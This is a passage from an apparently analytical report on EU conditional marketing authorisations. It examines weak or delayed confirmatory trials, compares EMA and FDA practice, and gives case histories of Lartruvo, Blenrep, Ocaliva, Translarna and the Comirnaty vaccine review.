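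Of the ten medicines that did convert, six did so about 7 to 15 months after their last listed due date, which gives an idea of the normal delay. Lorlatinib, 9 months past its date, was within that range, and selpercatinib, at 1 month, had not yet reached it. Sotorasib and trastuzumab deruxtecan were well beyond it, so something other than an ordinary assessment probably held them up, and only the renewal documents for each drug could show what. A long delay need not reflect badly on the drug. European treatment guidelines give trastuzumab deruxtecan their highest grade of recommendation for the use that the Commission first authorised, a grade that only five of the 26 medicines achieved.

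### Studies too weak to settle the question

A study can be delivered on time and still not show whether the medicine works. In the first decade, the CHMP required 77 clinical studies from the makers of the 30 medicines. Prescrire International's *Conditional marketing authorisation* (2018), a critique in a journal that reviews medicines, points out that 28 of these studies had no comparison group and 25 were exploratory. It also repeats the Mario Negri researchers' complaint that only 9 had overall survival as a main measure.

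The complaint about survival is somewhat unfair, because the 77 include studies of flu vaccines and HIV drugs, for which survival would be an odd choice. All nine were among the 37 cancer studies, so the relevant share is about a quarter. That is still low for drugs usually meant to help people live longer.

The EMA answers the point about comparison groups by counting medicines instead of studies. For 25 of the 30 medicines, at least one study before or after authorisation compared the medicine with a placebo, another drug or the usual treatment. This is a reasonable reply, because one good randomised trial can settle a question that several smaller studies leave open. However, it does not cover the other five medicines, and a comparison from before authorisation may not address the doubt that made the authorisation conditional.

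The choice of outcome is a more persistent problem. *The Role of Regulator-Imposed Post-Approval Studies in Health Technology Assessments* covers 36 medicines from 2006 to 2018. Only one had a study with a clinical outcome as its main measure when the Commission authorised it. The follow-up obligations brought such a study for nine. For the other 27, a company could meet its obligations in full without a study whose main measure directly tested whether patients were better off.

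The confirmatory trial for Adcetris was both delayed and weakly designed. The company had tested the drug in single-arm trials, and the CHMP asked for another single-arm trial to confirm the results in one group of lymphoma patients. This trial was given five extra years. Even if it had finished on time, doctors would have learned more about how often tumours shrink and for how long, but little about whether patients live longer than they would on another treatment.

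EFPIA argues that randomised trials may not be acceptable when patients have no good alternative. Even if a company can run one, patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug after a short time or when their disease gets worse. Suppose half the patients in Exemplib's comparison group start taking Exemplib once their tumours grow. If the drug works, it will lengthen their lives too, which will shrink the difference between the groups. A small difference in survival could then mean either that the drug doesn't work or that many patients in the comparison group also took it.

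This is a serious difficulty, though companies can sometimes overcome it. When ofatumumab, a leukaemia drug, received a conditional authorisation based on a single-arm trial, the EMA asked for a randomised trial in the same group of very ill patients, and the company completed it on time.

An obligation without a randomised trial is not always weak, because a study without a comparison group can answer some questions. *Addressing Efficacy Uncertainties in Expedited Programs for Gene Therapy Products* (Nakamura, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 gene therapies with conditional authorisations. For seven of them, the company had already measured something that matters to patients, such as bleeding in people with haemophilia. For the haemophilia treatments, the main open question was how long the effect would last, and following the treated patients for more years is a sensible way to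 find out.

### Conversion without proof of benefit

Conversion to a standard authorisation doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has shown that patients live longer or feel better.

The Commission authorised rucaparib, a drug for ovarian cancer, in May 2018 for patients with a BRCA mutation whose cancer had come back after at least two rounds of chemotherapy. In the single-arm studies behind that decision, tumours shrank in about 55% of patients. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues report that a later randomised trial, ARIEL4, found no survival advantage over chemotherapy, but their table lists the drug as converted to a standard authorisation in November 2022.

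The standard authorisation did not cover the use that had failed. In July 2022, after reviewing the final survival results of ARIEL4, the EMA recommended that doctors stop using rucaparib to treat these patients. The drug kept a second use, as maintenance treatment for patients whose cancer has responded to chemotherapy. The follow-up therefore worked for the first use, although patients had been taking the drug for four years by then. A table that records only whether an authorisation converted would omit both the failed use and the delay.

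Ofatumumab is a better example of conversion without proof. The main test in its randomised trial was whether the drug delayed the cancer's growth, as judged by independent reviewers. It did not, and patients who took the drug did not live longer than those who received the treatment their doctors chose. The doctors running the trial did judge that the cancer grew more slowly with ofatumumab, and patients taking it went longer before they needed another treatment. The Commission converted the authorisation despite the failed main test, and the company later withdrew the drug for commercial reasons.

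The CHMP may have had defensible reasons for giving weight to the favourable results. But the doctors' assessments are weaker evidence than those of independent reviewers, because doctors who know which patients are taking the new drug may interpret those patients' ambiguous scans more favourably. Ofatumumab's company did the right kind of study in the right patients by the original date, but the study did not confirm the benefit.

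*Pre-approval and post-approval availability of evidence and clinical benefit* (Bloem, Bot and colleagues, 2022) compared cancer medicines that had converted from conditional to standard authorisation with cancer medicines that had standard authorisation from the start, and found similar levels of evidence and clinical benefit. This suggests that medicines approved through the conditional route are no worse than those approved through the standard route, provided they convert. It doesn't show that their benefit is large, because standard authorisation doesn't require a large benefit either.

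Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues found clinical-benefit scores for 18 of their 26 medicines, and only three of the 18 showed a substantial benefit. But these scores are based on studies from before authorisation, so they reflect how little doctors knew at the start more than what the follow-up revealed.

### How the United States compares

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval, the nearest American equivalent, since 1992. Salcher-Konrad and colleagues compared how the two agencies handled the same 21 uses of cancer drugs. In 17 of them, the agencies relied on the same main trials, so most differences in the evidence they asked for after approval reflect the agencies' choices.

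| | EMA | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals with follow-up studies in patients | 12 | 17 |
| Of these, approvals with at least one randomised trial | 50% | 82% |
| Of these, approvals with a single-arm or observational study | 75% | 29% |
| Follow-up studies in the same kind of patients as the approved use* | 87% | 59% |
| Obligations that were late* | 61% | 40% |

*Conditional authorisations and accelerated approvals only.

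The FDA asked for stronger study designs and got the results sooner, but it often accepted trials in a different group of patients, typically people at an earlier stage of the disease. Such patients are easier to recruit, and there may be an established treatment to compare the drug with. The EMA usually asked for studies of the patients who were actually taking the drug, but accepted weaker evidence. Neither approach is clearly better, because both leave doctors uncertain. The FDA's record on delays looks slightly better than it was, because in five cases the agency released companies from their obligations and counted those obligations as met on time.

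The comparison also shows what can happen when a regulator asks for no further evidence. Ponatinib, another leukaemia drug, received a standard authorisation in the EU on the basis of a single-arm trial. The FDA saw a possible safety problem in the same trial, so it granted only accelerated approval and required a randomised trial. The company had to stop the randomised trial early because patients taking ponatinib suffered more serious side effects. The drug temporarily left the US market and returned for a narrower group of patients. The EMA also reviewed the new data, which it had only because the FDA had required the trial, and concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks.

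In December 2022, Congress tightened the American rules through the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report on the trial's progress every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing an approval. The delays Salcher-Konrad and colleagues measured all predate this law.

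The European record gives some support to starting trials early. Manellari and colleagues found that medicines with a large late-stage trial already running at authorisation took 2.4 years on average to convert to standard authorisation, against 3.3 years for those with no such trial. Alectinib, a lung cancer drug whose randomised trial was in progress, converted in under ten months. The evidence is far from conclusive, because the averages cover only medicines that did convert, and companies with a promising drug may be quicker to start a large trial. But medicines that had already completed a late-stage trial took longest, at 5.3 years, perhaps because a trial that had finished without satisfying the CHMP was a sign of a harder problem.

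In the first decade, 48 of the 77 studies that the CHMP required were already under way when it gave its opinion, so companies often met the new American standard without a rule requiring it. The CHMP could insist on this in the remaining cases, since it can refuse a medicine when the company seems unlikely to deliver the complete data. It has seldom used this power. Of the 22 applications for conditional authorisation that failed between 2006 and 2016, the CHMP cited doubts about the future data in only one.

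## Four medicines whose confirmatory evidence failed

When a confirmatory study fails, the CHMP and the Commission have to decide whether to take away a medicine that patients are already using. They never did so in the scheme's first ten years, but have since done so several times, at very different speeds. Lartruvo, a cancer drug, lost its authorisation about six months after its confirmatory study failed. Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease in children, stayed on sale for more than nine years after its first confirmatory trial failed.

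### Lartruvo

The American company Eli Lilly developed Lartruvo (olaratumab) for advanced soft tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer of tissues such as muscle, fat and blood vessels. Doctors gave it with doxorubicin, an older chemotherapy drug. The Commission authorised Lartruvo on 9 November 2016 for adults who could not have surgery or radiotherapy and had not taken doxorubicin before.

The evidence came from a randomised trial of 133 patients. Those who took Lartruvo with doxorubicin lived for a median of 26.5 months, compared with 14.7 months for those who took doxorubicin alone. This looked like better evidence than most conditional cancer medicines have, because the trial had a comparison group and measured survival directly. The trial's main weakness was its small size. Lilly had also designed it mainly to test how long patients went before their cancer grew, and on that measure Lartruvo added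 only about two and a half months.

The CHMP made the authorisation conditional on the results of ANNOUNCE, a larger trial with 509 patients. Everyone received doxorubicin plus either Lartruvo or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. Lilly had begun enrolling patients in 2015, before the approval.

In the first results, from January 2019, patients on Lartruvo lived for a median of 20.4 months and those on placebo for 19.8, according to EMA's account of the case, *Lartruvo*. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast patients die in the two groups, was 1.05, where 1 means the same rate and anything lower favours the drug. Lilly also analysed leiomyosarcoma, a common type of soft tissue sarcoma, separately and found no benefit. The cancer grew slightly sooner in patients who took Lartruvo, after 5.4 months against 6.8. The trial revealed no new safety problems.

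The gain in median survival shrank from nearly twelve months in the early trial to about two weeks in ANNOUNCE. Patients on doxorubicin alone lived five months longer in ANNOUNCE than in the early trial, and patients on Lartruvo lived six months less. The early trial had only about 65 people in each group, so a few who did unusually well or badly could move the median a long way. Chance is a particular problem for conditional authorisation because companies apply early when a small trial looks spectacular, and such trials are more likely than others to have been lucky. The CHMP asks for a compelling early benefit as protection against missing data, but a small trial can show one by chance.

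The authorities reacted within days. By 23 January the EMA had advised doctors not to start new patients on the drug, the first time it had done this with a conditionally authorised medicine, as Pink Sheet's *No New Patients For Lartruvo In EU After Trial Failure* (2019) reported. On 31 January the Commission asked for a formal review under Article 20 of Regulation 726/2004, which it can use whenever it has concerns about a medicine. The CHMP finished its review on 26 April and recommended revoking the authorisation, which the Commission did on 19 July 2019.

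Lilly accepted the decision and announced that it would take Lartruvo off the market. PMLive, a pharmaceutical news site, described the withdrawal as probably the first of its kind to cover both the United States and Europe since early approvals became common. Lilly had few grounds to object, because ANNOUNCE was a large, blinded trial of the same drug combination in the same kind of patient.

Citeline's *Lilly’s Lartruvo Withdrawal Stirs Questions About Payment For Accelerated Approval Drugs* reports that Peter Bach, a researcher at the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre in New York, asked whether Lilly would refund the insurers and health systems that had paid for Lartruvo. The EU's rules on conditional authorisation do not require refunds. A company can therefore keep what it earns between approval and the bad result, even if the drug turns out to have had no benefit.

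### Blenrep

Blenrep (belantamab mafodotin) treats multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Its antibody attaches to myeloma cells and carries a poison into them. GSK, a British company, received a conditional authorisation for it in August 2020. The authorisation covered adults who had already had at least four treatments and whose cancer did not respond to certain other drugs and had worsened since their last treatment.

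In the main study, every patient took Blenrep at one of two doses, so there was no comparison group. The cancer responded in about a third of the 97 patients on the dose that GSK went on to sell, a substantial rate for people who had run out of most other options. Blenrep often damages the surface of the eye, which can blur vision.

The follow-up trial, DREAMM-3, randomly assigned patients to Blenrep alone or to a combination of two existing drugs, pomalidomide and dexamethasone. It admitted people after only two previous treatments, so many were at an earlier stage than the patients Blenrep was authorised for. The main measure was how long patients lived without their cancer getting worse.

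GSK announced in November 2022 that the trial had failed. Its main test compared how quickly patients in the two groups got worse or died over the whole period, and found a hazard ratio of 1.03, with a margin of error from 0.72 to 1.47. The median time before this happened was longer with Blenrep, at 11.2 months against 7.0, but a median records only when half of a group has got worse or died. Patients in both groups lived for about 21 months.

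Blenrep failed in a different way from Lartruvo. In ANNOUNCE, patients who added Lartruvo to their chemotherapy did no better than patients who added a placebo, so the drug almost certainly had no benefit. In DREAMM-3, Blenrep did about as well as two drugs that doctors already used. It evidently had some effect on myeloma, but GSK had not shown that it was better than the alternative, and it caused eye problems.

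Patients had a reasonable case for keeping Blenrep authorised. The CHMP consulted cancer experts, who agreed that DREAMM-3 did not confirm the drug's effectiveness. Most still thought that it could be an option for some patients who could not have other treatments, according to the EMA statement in Onco This Week's *EMA confirms recommendation for non-renewal of authorisation of multiple myeloma medicine Blenrep*. Myeloma Patients Europe accepted in *EMA CHMP confirms recommendation for non-renewal of Blenrep marketing authorisation* that the trial had limitations, but said that heavily treated patients were benefiting, particularly those who could not get or tolerate other drugs aimed at the same target on myeloma cells.

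The CHMP concluded that Blenrep's benefits no longer outweighed its risks. It could have tried to limit the medicine to the patients the experts had in mind, but that narrower use would still have needed a confirmed benefit, and GSK had no randomised evidence on those patients.

The FDA acted faster than the European regulators. At its request, GSK began withdrawing Blenrep from the US market in the same month as the bad result, according to The Pharma Letter's *Multiple myeloma drug Blenrep authorization should not be renewed, says EMA* (2023). In the EU, the CHMP considered the trial as part of the annual renewal and first recommended against renewal in September 2023. GSK asked for a re-examination, and the committee confirmed its opinion in December. On 23 February 2024, the Commission decided not to renew the authorisation, according to EMA's *Blenrep*. European doctors could therefore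 prescribe the drug for about 15 months after GSK announced the failure.

By then, GSK had better results from other trials. In DREAMM-7, patients took either Blenrep or daratumumab, a widely used myeloma drug, each with two other drugs. The median time before patients' cancer got worse or they died was 36.6 months in the Blenrep group and 13.4 months in the daratumumab group. Patients also clearly benefited in DREAMM-8, which tested Blenrep in a different combination. In July 2025 the Commission authorised Blenrep again, in these two combinations, for patients who had already had at least one treatment.

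Blenrep was off the EU market for about 17 months and came back for a larger group of patients. Its return does not mean that the CHMP was wrong to end the first authorisation, because GSK had failed to show that Blenrep was good enough on its own and only later showed that it was in combination. If the authorities had kept the first authorisation while waiting for better results, doctors could have gone on prescribing Blenrep alone. Its return also suggests that the authorities can be firmer, because a company with a useful drug can apply again when it has the evidence, though patients who might have benefited go without the drug in the meantime.

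### Ocaliva

In primary biliary cholangitis, the immune system slowly destroys the bile ducts in the liver. Bile builds up and scars the liver, and some patients eventually need a transplant. The usual treatment, ursodeoxycholic acid (UDCA), does not work well enough for some patients, and in 2016 the EU had no other authorised drug for them.

The first medicine was Ocaliva (obeticholic acid). The evidence came from POISE, a trial in which 216 patients took the drug or a placebo for a year. According to *Optimizing Care in Primary Biliary Cholangitis*, 46% to 47% of patients on Ocaliva reached the target for two substances in the blood that indicate liver damage, compared with 10% on placebo. The CHMP took this as a sign of future improvement in the liver, but nobody had shown that patients on Ocaliva were less likely to die or need a transplant.

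The Commission granted the conditional authorisation in December 2016 and required two more studies. The important one was COBALT, a randomised trial that compared Ocaliva with a placebo and counted deaths, liver transplants and signs of liver failure, such as severe internal bleeding. These events take years to happen, so patients had to stay in the trial that long while their doctors could prescribe Ocaliva outside it.

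Many patients did not stay in COBALT, and the company stopped the trial early, in December 2021. The reason, according to *Obeticholic Acid and Other Farnesoid-X-Receptor (FXR) Agonists*, was that a long placebo-controlled trial was no longer feasible once patients could get treatment commercially. When the trial ended, 48 of the 168 patients in the Ocaliva group (28.6%) had suffered one of the events, as had 48 of the 166 in the placebo group (28.9%). The hazard ratio was 1.01, with a margin of error from 0.68 to 1.51, according to EMA's *Ocaliva*. The result is therefore compatible with the drug preventing almost a third of these events or causing half as many again.

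#### Was the trial fair?

Ocaliva lowers an enzyme that doctors routinely measure in these patients, and it often causes itching. Patients and doctors could therefore often guess who was taking the placebo, and some patients in the placebo group left the trial or started taking the commercial drug.

A standard analysis counts every patient in the group they were originally assigned to, so switching makes an effective drug's benefit look smaller, as it would in Exemplib's trial. Suppose 30 in 100 patients suffer one of these events without Ocaliva and 20 in 100 with it. If half the placebo group switches to Ocaliva early on, about 25 in 100 of that group will suffer an event instead of 30. The difference between the groups falls from 10 in 100 to 5 in 100. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many patients, and COBALT had only 334.

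The trial's researchers tried to correct for the switching with statistical methods, which moved the results in Ocaliva's favour. They also compared patients on Ocaliva with patients in American insurance records who had not taken it. After they weighted the groups to make them similar, 10.1% of patients on Ocaliva had died, received a transplant or suffered a comparable event, compared with 21.5% of the others. If the drug caused that difference, it was very effective.

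Advanz Pharma, the British company that acquired the European rights in 2022, objected that the CHMP had relied on one flawed trial and given too little weight to such evidence (*Advanz Pharma’s response to European Commission revocation of conditional marketing authorisation*, carried by Medthority, 2024). The CHMP had considered the other evidence, consulted liver specialists and heard from patients before deciding that the supporting studies could not outweigh COBALT's negative result.

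COBALT is weak evidence that Ocaliva does nothing, because an effective drug could easily have failed in such a trial. But the comparison with insurance records is also weak, because researchers can adjust only for differences that appear in the records. The statistical corrections have a similar problem, since they rely on assumptions about why patients switched.

Under a conditional authorisation, the company has to confirm the medicine's benefit, and nobody had confirmed Ocaliva's after almost eight years. If the CHMP had instead had to show that Ocaliva doesn't work, COBALT would not have been enough. The risks were better established than the benefit. The *Austrian Society of Gastroenterology and Hepatology (ÖGGH) consensus on primary biliary cholangitis* notes that doctors had linked Ocaliva to liver failure in some patients with advanced scarring, who were later told not to take it.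 The committee's decision was defensible, although it may have removed a drug that works.

The early approval itself helped to cause the problem, and it did more than slow recruitment. COBALT lost patients it had already recruited.

#### The revocation and the court

In October 2023 the CHMP concluded that COBALT had failed to show a clinical benefit. The company offered to limit Ocaliva to a narrower group of patients, according to the Lithuanian version of the committee's conclusions (EMA, *Mokslinės išvados*). The Commission requested a formal review on 12 October. In that review the CHMP looked separately at patients with early-stage disease and found that COBALT showed no benefit for them either. The committee recommended revocation on 27 June 2024, and the Commission revoked the authorisation on 30 August.

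Advanz filed a case on 3 September at the General Court, the EU court that hears companies' challenges to Commission decisions. The court's president suspended the revocation the next day. BioWorld's *Advanz wins stay, keeps PBC drug Ocaliva on Europe market for now* reported that Ocaliva stayed on the market for about 7,000 existing patients and that new patients could still start taking it.

On 26 November the president cancelled his own order, and the revocation took effect again. According to Advanz Pharma (2024), the court considered only whether the revocation would cause the company serious and irreparable damage, and did not assess the effect on patients. It left the dispute over COBALT and the validity of the revocation to the main case, on which Advanz expected a ruling in 2025.

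Advanz argued that patients without Ocaliva would face a higher risk of serious liver damage, transplants and death. The EMA let the company keep supplying existing patients through special programmes where national authorities allowed it. Ocaliva was later withdrawn in the United States at the FDA's request, but it kept its authorisation in the United Kingdom.

New patients soon had an alternative. In September 2024, while the suspension was in force, the Commission conditionally authorised another drug, Iqirvo, for the same group of patients. That authorisation also relied on blood tests and required the company to show later that patients were better off.

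### Translarna

Duchenne muscular dystrophy mainly affects boys. Their muscles waste away because their bodies cannot make the protein dystrophin. Most lose the ability to walk in childhood or their early teens, and the disease eventually kills them. In some, the cause is a nonsense mutation, which puts a stop signal partway through the dystrophin gene. PTC Therapeutics, an American company, designed Translarna (ataluren) to make cells read past that signal.

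PTC first tested the drug against a placebo in 174 patients and measured how far they could walk in six minutes. After 48 weeks, patients on the lower of two doses had an advantage of about 30 metres over the placebo group, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Patients on the higher dose had no advantage. PTC argued that the drug works best at moderate doses. This is possible, but the lack of benefit at the higher dose could also mean that the apparent benefit at the lower dose was due to chance.

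The CHMP gave a negative opinion on Translarna in January 2014 and reversed it in May after a re-examination. The Commission granted the conditional authorisation that July, making Translarna the first drug any authority had approved for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. PTC had to run another trial to confirm that it worked.

#### Two more trials

The follow-up trial, ACT DMD, had 230 patients. In October 2015 PTC announced that the difference in walking distance was about 13 metres, too small to rule out chance. But among patients who could walk between 300 and 400 metres at the start, the difference was about 43 metres.

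A plausible explanation is that a benefit would be easiest to see in boys whose walking is moderately impaired. A boy who walks well may hardly decline within a year, whether or not he takes the drug, and the muscles of a boy who can barely walk may be too damaged for it to help. But researchers who divide patients into enough groups will often find one that did well by chance, so the result needed a further test.

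The CHMP accepted this reasoning, kept the medicine on the market and asked for a third trial, Study 041. The results came in June 2022. In the group of patients PTC had chosen for the main test, the difference was again too small to rule out chance, but among all 359 patients it was about 14 metres and statistically significant.

PTC could therefore point to three trials in which patients on Translarna at the authorised dose walked further than those on placebo. It also had registry data suggesting that treated boys kept walking for years longer than similar untreated boys. The committee could answer that the drug had failed the main test in all three trials, and that boys in one registry may differ from boys in another for reasons unrelated to the drug. The trials are consistent with a small benefit. They are hard to reconcile with the large one the registry data suggest, although a trial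 of a year or so might miss a benefit that builds up slowly.

For families, even a small benefit could be worth having. A boy who keeps walking for another year gains something he cannot get back later, and his parents had no other drug aimed at the cause of his disease. In *When family and societal expectations outweigh science* (2026), however, Gérvas, a retired doctor who has taught public health, considers Translarna a case in which hope prevailed over evidence. The committee acknowledged the great need for an effective treatment, but that need does not show that Translarna works.

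#### Eighteen months of opinions

The Commission had renewed the authorisation annually from 2015. The end began at the same CHMP meeting in September 2023 that produced the first negative opinion on Blenrep, but it took much longer:

- September 2023: the CHMP recommends not renewing the authorisation.
- January 2024: after a re-examination, it confirms its opinion.
- May 2024: PTC announces that the Commission has declined to adopt the opinion and sent it back to the committee.
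- June 2024: the CHMP reviews additional data, consults experts and recommends non-renewal again.
- October 2024: after another re-examination, it confirms this opinion too.
- 28 March 2025: the Commission decides not to renew the authorisation.

The Commission very rarely sends back an opinion. According to Citeline's *European Commission Dangles Conditional Approval Reprieve For PTC Therapeutics’ Translarna*, it did so for Translarna because experts from the member states had raised scientific questions and a recent court ruling had dealt with impartiality in the approval of medicines. A decision that ignored either might have been vulnerable in court. The extra round took most of a year and did not change the committee's conclusion. Medical Brief reports that in October 2024 the CHMP said the data were now comprehensive and did not confirm Translarna's effectiveness, even in the patients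 most likely to respond.

The committee found that the data it had did not show that the drug worked, which is different from finding that more research was needed.

Translarna stayed on sale while the renewal was pending, so PTC had a good reason to use every available procedure. Fidelity's *European Commission Declines To Renew Marketing Authorization Of Translarna Duchenne Muscular Disorder* puts the drug's worldwide net revenue at $339.9 million in 2024, or more than $900,000 a day. PTC may well have believed in its drug, but a company that didn't would have had the same incentive.

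A group of Italian mothers of boys with Duchenne founded an association in Parma the day after the Commission's decision and sued in April 2025 to overturn it. The General Court ruled the case inadmissible on 12 January 2026 without considering the evidence on Translarna. Cuatrecasas' *The GCEU denies standing to a patients’ association* (2026) explains that the Commission had addressed its decision to the company, and the association could not show that the decision affected it or its members individually, in a way that set them apart from other parents. Patients' associations can intervene in someone else's case but will rarely be able to bring their own, so families who want a drug generally have to rely on the company to sue.

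Supply continued in some countries after the EU authorisation ended. EU law lets a country allow an unauthorised medicine for individual patients and temporarily permit supply of a medicine that has left the market to people already taking it. PTC said it would work country by country to keep providing Translarna where it could. France ended its special reimbursement on 17 June 2025, according to the Institut de Myologie's *DMD* (2025). In the United Kingdom, which makes its own decisions, the drug remained approved for use in the National Health Service, according to Duchenne UK's *European Commission decides not to renew the market authorisation of Translarna*.

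### Why some endings took longer

The delay consists of the time from the failed trial to the CHMP's first negative opinion and the time from that opinion to the end of the authorisation. For Lartruvo, each period lasted about three months. For Ocaliva, the first lasted about two and a half years from the end of the trial, though the company needed some of that time to collect and analyse the data. The second, including the court case, lasted five months. For Translarna, nearly eight years passed between the failure of ACT DMD and the first negative opinion, and another 18 months passed before the authorisation ended.

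Most of the delay in the two slow cases therefore came before the committee said no. The General Court kept Ocaliva on the market for only another twelve weeks. The parents' case did not delay the end of Translarna's authorisation, because they sued after it had ended.

Much of the earlier delay came from unclear trial results. ANNOUNCE left almost nothing to argue about, but after COBALT and the Translarna trials people could still honestly believe the drug worked, and each company could always propose another analysis, a narrower group of patients or a further study. The CHMP accepted such a proposal for Translarna after ACT DMD, and the next result came almost seven years later. An inconclusive trial therefore helps a company more than a clearly negative one, which is a bad incentive in a scheme that depends on companies to design and run the trials. The committee can reduce the problem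 by agreeing with the company in advance on what result would end the authorisation.

Whether patients have alternatives matters most when the evidence is unclear. Patients lose nothing when a drug that certainly doesn't work is withdrawn, even if they have no other treatment. But if the drug might work, withdrawing it by mistake is much worse for patients who have nothing else. Sarcoma patients could still take doxorubicin, and many myeloma patients could take newer drugs. Patients taking Ocaliva or Translarna had no comparable option for most of the time those drugs were on the market. This can explain why the authorities hesitated, but it does not show that they were right to. Patients without alternatives also need to know whether their drug works, and they may be less willing to join a trial of a new one while they are taking it.

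The influence of organised patients is harder to judge. Patients spoke up for Blenrep too, and it still left the market fairly quickly. Families may have had more influence on Translarna. Experts from national governments questioned the CHMP's opinion on that drug, but the public record doesn't show whether pressure from families led them to do so. The companies' interests also differed. Lilly gave up a drug that had clearly failed, and GSK had new trials on the way. PTC had a large income from Translarna and no better trial to replace the ones that had failed.

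Four cases are too few to separate these causes reliably, since the medicines with unclear trials were also the ones whose patients had the fewest alternatives. Some of the delay was avoidable whatever its cause. Within days of the first results, the EMA told doctors not to start new patients on Lartruvo, and it decided the drug's future later. This limits the harm from an ineffective drug while the committee examines the full data, without forcing existing patients to stop treatment in the meantime.

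| | Lartruvo | Blenrep | Ocaliva | Translarna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional authorisation | November 2016 | August 2020 | December 2016 | July 2014 |
| Main evidence at approval | 133 patients: median survival of 26.5 months against 14.7 | Response in about a third of 97 patients, with no other treatment for comparison | 216 patients: better blood tests in 46–47% against 10% | 174 patients: about 30 metres' advantage in walking distance, narrowly missing significance |
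| Confirmatory trial | ANNOUNCE | DREAMM-3 | COBALT | ACT DMD, then Study 041 |
| Result | No gain in survival | No better than two existing drugs | No difference from placebo, but patients had switched treatment | Both trials failed their main test |
| Date of the bad result | January 2019 | November 2022 | December 2021 (trial stopped) | October 2015 and June 2022 |
| From bad result to first negative opinion | 3 months | 10 months | 30 months | 7 years and 11 months after ACT DMD; 15 months after Study 041 |
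| From first negative opinion to end | 3 months | 5 months | 5 months, including 12 weeks of court suspension | 18 months |
| How it ended | Revocation, July 2019 | Non-renewal, February 2024 | Revocation, August 2024, back in force in November 2024 | Non-renewal, March 2025 |
| Afterwards | Left the market | New authorisation in July 2025, in combination with other drugs | Special programmes for existing patients | Continued supply in some countries |

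## The COVID-19 vaccines

The European Commission authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine, Comirnaty, on 21 December 2020, three weeks after the formal application. Comirnaty, developed by the German company BioNTech and the American company Pfizer, received a conditional marketing authorisation, the same kind that Translarna held for almost eleven years. Four more vaccines received one within the next twelve months: Moderna's and AstraZeneca's in January 2021, Janssen's in March and Novavax's in December.

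| Date | What happened to Comirnaty |
|---|---|
| 6 October 2020 | The EMA starts its rolling review with data from laboratory and animal studies |
| 6 November 2020 | The CHMP adopts a first interim opinion, and the company submits data on manufacturing |
| 30 November 2020 | The CHMP adopts a second interim opinion, and the company applies for authorisation |
| 21 December 2020 | The CHMP recommends a conditional authorisation, and the Commission grants it |
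| 3 November 2021 | The Commission renews the authorisation |
| 10 October 2022 | The Commission converts it to a standard authorisation |

### How the review took three weeks

Companies normally submit their whole file at once. In a rolling review, the EMA assesses data in batches as they arrive, so that less work remains when the company applies. The EMA's *Assessment report Comirnaty* (2021) lists the steps of a review that took 76 days from the first batch of data to the CHMP's opinion, with only the last 21 after the formal application. The committee dealt with the animal studies and much of the manufacturing data before the application. The main trial results included data up to 14 November, so the committee had to assess them largely in the final three weeks.

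The Commission also saved time by authorising Comirnaty on the day of the EMA's opinion, with the member states' endorsement, instead of taking the 67 days it was allowed (European Commission, 2020).

This speed was new for the conditional route. Ghadanian and Schafheutle (2023), in *Comparison between European Medicines Agency and US Food and Drug Administration*, cite earlier research that found conditional authorisations took longer to review than standard ones between 1995 and 2016. The median review time for the COVID-19 vaccines and treatments that took the conditional route in the first two years of the pandemic was 24 days.

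### What the trial showed

The company randomly assigned about 44,000 people to receive two injections, three weeks apart, of either the vaccine or salt water. It then counted those who fell ill with confirmed COVID-19 at least seven days after the second dose. Among people with no sign of an earlier infection, there were 8 cases in the vaccine group of 18,198 and 162 in the placebo group of 18,325. The groups were almost the same size, so the vaccine group should have had about 160 cases if the vaccine had no effect. It had 5% of that number, so the vaccine's efficacy was 95%, with a margin of error from 90% to 98%.

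The company had planned to do the final analysis once 164 participants had fallen ill. COVID-19 was spreading so fast that the vaccine trial had 170 cases about six months after it began, whereas Exemplib's trial will take three years to record enough deaths.

The evidence for Comirnaty was far better than the evidence behind most conditional authorisations. It came from a very large randomised trial that measured illness itself instead of a surrogate endpoint.

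The trial still left important questions open. Participants' median follow-up was about a month and a half for efficacy and two months for safety, so nobody knew how long protection would last. The trial was not designed to test whether vaccinated people could still infect others. It excluded pregnant women and people with weakened immune systems, and only five of the vaccinated people in the efficacy analysis were over 85.

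The trial also provided little direct evidence on severe COVID-19. The main analysis found one severe case in the vaccine group and three in the placebo group. With so few cases, the result was compatible with anything from the vaccine preventing nearly all severe illness to it more than doubling the risk. The CHMP nevertheless thought that protection was likely, partly because flu and rotavirus vaccines that prevent mild illness work even better against severe illness. This inference was reasonable, but the trial had not confirmed it.

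### The obligations

The CHMP attached six specific obligations to the authorisation, five on the quality of the product and only one on its effects on people. The committee added a seventh in November 2021, when it extended the vaccine's use to children aged 5 to 11.

| What the company owed | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A fuller analysis of the active substance and the finished vaccine | July 2021 | Fulfilled, February 2022 |
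| Better quality controls, including limits that each batch must meet | July 2021 | Fulfilled, February 2022 |
| Evidence that the manufacturing process gives consistent results | March 2021 | Fulfilled, May 2021 |
| Details of how suppliers make and test ALC-0315, a new fatty ingredient | July 2021 | Fulfilled, December 2021 |
| The same for ALC-0159, another new ingredient | July 2021 | Fulfilled, December 2021 |
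| The final report of the main trial | December 2023 | Removed from the list in 2022 |
| The final report of the trial in children | December 2024 | Removed from the list in 2022 |

The rules allow gaps in the manufacturing data only in a recognised emergency, and Comirnaty's data had several. The vaccine contains mRNA, a molecule that the body's cells use as instructions for building one of the virus's proteins. The company made the mRNA for the trial by one process, then changed the process to produce far larger amounts. Trial participants had therefore received a slightly different product from the one the Commission was about to authorise, and the company had to show with laboratory tests that the two were comparable.

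The commercial batches contained somewhat more incomplete mRNA than the trial batches, which worried the CHMP because nobody had fully analysed the fragments. Cells might build unintended proteins from them, and the immune system might react. The CHMP considered this unlikely because each kind of fragment was present in tiny amounts and the trial vaccine had contained such fragments too. It allowed the vaccine to be sold while the company completed the analysis.

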